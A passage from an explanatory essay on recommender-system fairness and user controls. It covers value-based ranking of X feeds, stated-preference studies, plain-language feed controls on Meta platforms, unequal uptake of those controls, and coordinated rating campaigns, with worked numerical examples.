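| Larger group | 0.70 + 2 × 0.50 = 1.70 | 0.60 + 2 × 0.30 = 1.20 | A |
| Smaller group | 0.70 + 2 × 0.20 = 1.10 | 0.60 + 2 × 0.30 = 1.20 | B |

Any weight above 1 on the survey answer would have the same result, and the site does not need to know anyone's demographic group. It does need data that distinguishes people who need work from people who are browsing, such as their recent searches. Without it, the site would predict the average answer for everybody, 44% for job A and 30% for job B, and the smaller group would see job A as before. The survey therefore turns a problem with the weights into a prediction problem, which companies are better equipped to solve. Meta lists bias and sparse user data among the difficulties it still faces, and people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't.

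The wording of the question also matters. In Misirlic and colleagues' survey of short-video users, people with and without ADHD found the videos similarly relevant to their interests, but those with ADHD felt more regret about watching them. A model trained on how well videos match people's interests would not capture that difference. Asking people the next morning whether they were glad to have watched might reveal it.

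### Ranking posts by the reader's values

Users can also set the weights themselves. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people rank their own X feeds by Schwartz's 19 basic values, the same list that Epstein and colleagues used in their audit. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post with its images and links, and scores how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strong). The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. If $s_{iv}$ is post $i$'s score on value $v$ and $w_v$ is the user's weight, the post's total is

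$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{v=1}^{19} w_v\,s_{iv}$$

This is the serving model's weighted sum with values in place of predicted actions. Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and wealth −1. A post about a neighbour's charity run that scores 5 on caring and 2 on achievement gets 5 + 1 = 6. A post about a promotion and a new car that scores 6 on achievement and 5 on wealth gets 3 − 5 = −2, which ranks it below a post that expresses no values and gets 0. Posts with equal totals keep the order X gave them.

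The researchers checked the model's scores against 4,562 posts, each labelled by at least four people. The model's scores differed from the average human label by 0.95 points on average, while one person's label differed from the average of the others' labels by 1.07. A drawback of adding up the scores is that a bland post can outrank a moving one. For someone who gives every caring and egalitarian value a weight of 1, a bland post that scores 2 on each of four such values gets a total of 8, and a moving post that scores 6 on caring alone gets only 6.

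In the first experiment, 141 American X users filled in a 57-question survey about their values. Each then saw two feeds of 20 posts side by side, both drawn from about 270 posts that X had recommended to them. One feed was in X's order, and the other was ranked by one value important to the participant. When asked which feed contained more of that value, participants chose correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. If people guessed whenever they could not tell, they recognised the feed in about half of the trials. Participants were correct in 90% of trials for caring and 62% for freedom to determine one's own actions.

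The second experiment gave 250 people a slider for each of 19 values. The researchers randomly set the number of sliders each person could move to between one and five, or all 19. Later, those who moved just one slider recognised their own feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who moved more. After that first drop, additional sliders made little difference. Some participants complained that they could not move enough sliders, and some who could move all 19 felt overwhelmed.

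For the 47 people with all 19 sliders, the researchers compared the order of posts in the new feeds with X's order. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.06, so the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected from random orders. The new feeds had much more content about the welfare of others, and Epstein and colleagues had found that X demotes such content.

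Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because shuffling the posts at random would also produce a tau of about zero. Both experiments mainly tested whether people could recognise the value-based feed, not whether they would rather read it. A feed full of earnest posts about caring may be easy to recognise but tiring to use. X had also chosen all the posts beforehand, so the experiments could not show how much people would like a feed that drew on everything available.

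The settings also show that a general survey of values cannot replace asking people about their feeds. The average correlation between what participants said they valued in life and how they set the sliders was 0.39. This is clearly positive, but many people could still value ambition without wanting to read about other people's ambition.

Users can only give weight to the values that a system offers them. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, took 145 values from six lists, some written by psychologists and some by researchers of social media. They removed values that they could not identify in a single post and merged those that tended to occur together, which left 78. Their browser extension lets people move posts on X up or down according to any of these values. In an experiment with 257 people, those with the full set of values could describe what they wanted more precisely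 than those with a single list. People with unusual priorities have the most to gain from a long list, since a short one is more likely to leave out what they care about.

### Would people choose an echo chamber?

If people decide what they see, they may choose only posts they agree with. Milli and colleagues found some evidence of this on Twitter, where ranking tweets by users' own answers removed many tweets by their political opponents. Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion on Facebook.

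A small study of Americans aged 19 to 24 also found no sign of an echo chamber. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave participants one minute to react to eight posts in a mock feed. The participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed 20 people who had reacted to low-quality news but given it at most one coin.

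In the interview, each participant chose one of three imaginary young people (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a conservative) and designed a feed for that person. They decided which values should guide the feed, then selected and ordered posts from a set of 15. Finally, they compared the result with a feed that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook.

The participants' feeds had less in common with the engagement-based feed than random selections did. Their top posts came from much more trustworthy sources, and the mix of left- and right-leaning sources was about as even as in the engagement-based feed. Kim and colleagues infer that ranking by stated preferences need not create echo chambers.

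That limited conclusion is safe, since one counterexample is enough to show that something need not happen. But the researchers deliberately included posts from across the political spectrum, which made a one-sided feed harder to build. They also left out four people whose reactions matched their stated wishes. Most importantly, nobody was choosing their own reading, and people may prescribe more variety for an imaginary 21-year-old than they would accept for themselves.

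The result may therefore differ from the Twitter result because the two studies asked different questions. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see more tweets like the one in front of them, and people are likely to say no to an irritating tweet from an opponent. Kim and colleagues asked what a good feed should contain, and most people think a good feed contains several points of view. A platform could ask both questions, using answers about single posts to rank them and answers about the whole feed to set a minimum level of variety. To find out whether people would keep to such a minimum, researchers would have to let them control their own feeds for months and record how often they still saw posts by opponents.

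### Telling Facebook what to show

Sliders for 19 values are a research tool, but large platforms have begun to offer simpler controls. In October 2025, Instagram began testing Your Algorithm, a list of topics likely to interest a user, starting with its short videos. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* explains that Instagram first fills in the list from users' activity, and users can then edit it.

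On 13 October 2026, Facebook announced a version that accepts plain language. Users can add or remove topics, or tell a chatbot in their own words what they want to see (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The controls cover the main feed and Reels, and Facebook says recommendations change immediately. If someone marks a post "interested" or "not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it.

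People can express wishes in plain language that a weighted sum cannot represent. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to see caring and the security of society in political posts only, and no setting of their sliders allows this. On a job site, "I need work by March and can't move house" would be more informative to the site than hundreds of clicks. Such requests also avoid much of the legal difficulty with demographic weights, because the site changes a person's recommendations at that person's request.

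Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks which should count when a user's instruction conflicts with their later behaviour. He imagines someone who reads everything about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing articles about the illness. The reader asks Facebook to stop, then opens one more article about it. According to Trattner, Meta says it combines instructions with its existing signals, so an instruction is one piece of evidence among many.

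Suppose a platform counts "less of this" as 20 skipped posts on the topic, and counts each opened article on the topic as cancelling one skip. A request to avoid disaster videos would then be cancelled once the user had opened 20 articles about disasters, which a worried person can do in an evening. The people whose behaviour conflicts most with their wishes would have to repeat the request most often. These are the impulsive users in the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and they need the control most.

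Users' instructions can conflict with their behavior. When Facebook introduced buttons to show more or less of something, Meta noted that users sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind. Always following the instructions would also be a mistake, because people forget old settings and their interests change. For example, a user who blocked posts about babies at 25 may want to see them at 32.

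Trattner proposes distinguishing between kinds of request. "Show less" can remain a flexible preference that later behaviour may change, but a request to pause a topic for a month, or to exclude it until further notice, should hold for as long as the user specified. He would also have platforms explain what will replace those topics, and would test whether excluded topics come back early. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that Threads, another of Meta's platforms, already has a control with a fixed term. Users can write a public post addressed to "Dear Algo", and the request affects their feed for three days.

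European law requires less than Trattner proposes. As he explains, the Digital Services Act makes platforms describe the main parameters of their recommenders and the options for changing them. The largest platforms must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling. That version protects people who don't want a platform to learn individual weights from their behaviour, but those who choose it also lose the personal recommendations that suit them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that users' feedback have "lasting effects", but the guidelines are voluntary.

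### Who uses the controls

Controls help the people who use them, so unequal use can create a gap in utility between groups that want the same thing. Suppose two groups of job seekers both get a utility of 0.20 from job A and 0.50 from job C, and the site shows everyone job A unless they change their settings, in which case it shows them job C. If 40% of one group and 10% of the other change their settings, the first group's average utility is 0.32 and the second's is 0.23.

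No platform seems to have published figures on how use of these controls varies with age, education, language or disability, but availability certainly differs between users. Meta's list of settings, *User Control* (updated March 2026), says the exact controls depend on the user's region and type of device. Dear Algo started in only four countries, all mainly English-speaking.

When people have the same controls, it is hard to predict who will use them. Dissatisfied users have more reason to use them, which would reduce the shortfall of badly served groups, but they may doubt that the controls would help. In the survey that Kim and colleagues ran before their interviews, the participants most satisfied with their feeds felt in control of them, and one wrote, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content." Dissatisfied participants tended to think the algorithm had its own agenda. The study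 is too small to show whether using controls makes people satisfied or satisfied people overestimate their control.

Letting users adjust controls in plain language should help people who would never look through a settings menu. It could also create a new inequality if the language model works better for some dialects or ways of asking than others. Explanations may also help users see what to correct. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) describes a feature that shows users how their past activity may have led to a particular video. But as Trattner points out, people who never open the settings still need safe defaults, even if the controls improve. A company could check its defaults by comparing utility between groups among users who have changed nothing.

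### Rating books on other people's behalf

Some users try to correct a platform's recommendations for others. On TikTok, readers who believe the algorithm suppresses books by marginalised authors have organised campaigns to interact with those books. Fedorova and colleagues analyse when such a campaign works.

In the example of 80 readers who like a popular book and 20 who like a niche one, the platform ignored any pattern of ratings weaker than 5, so it recommended the popular book to everyone. If 20 of the majority also rate the niche book, the minority's pattern becomes strong enough for the platform to use once those ratings exceed about 0.63. But if the ratings go above 1, the platform will infer that those 20 readers prefer the niche book and recommend it to them too. Fedorova and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable rating if there is one, though the participants have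 to share information and agree on the same rating.

A successful campaign also benefits the platform. With ratings of 0.8, everyone gets their favourite book and users' total utility rises from 80 to 100. The sum of all ratings, which a platform might use as its measure of engagement, rises from 100 to 116. The campaigners see their campaign as a protest against the algorithm, but it increases the company's engagement and gives it less reason to fix the problem they are working around.

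The analysis does not count the time participants spend on books they don't much like. The technique makes the minority's recommendations depend on the majority's goodwill, and people with worse motives, such as those who organise bots or mass negative reviews, can use it too. Threads has a version with less room for abuse, because reposting someone else's Dear Algo request applies it to the reposter's own feed.

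Coordinated ratings can help only if the platform has failed to learn what a group will click on or buy. On the job site, the predictions for the smaller group are already exact. If thousands of sympathetic users applied for job B without wanting it, they would raise its predicted applications and might push it above job A. But the larger group would then see job B too, and employers would have to read the insincere applications.
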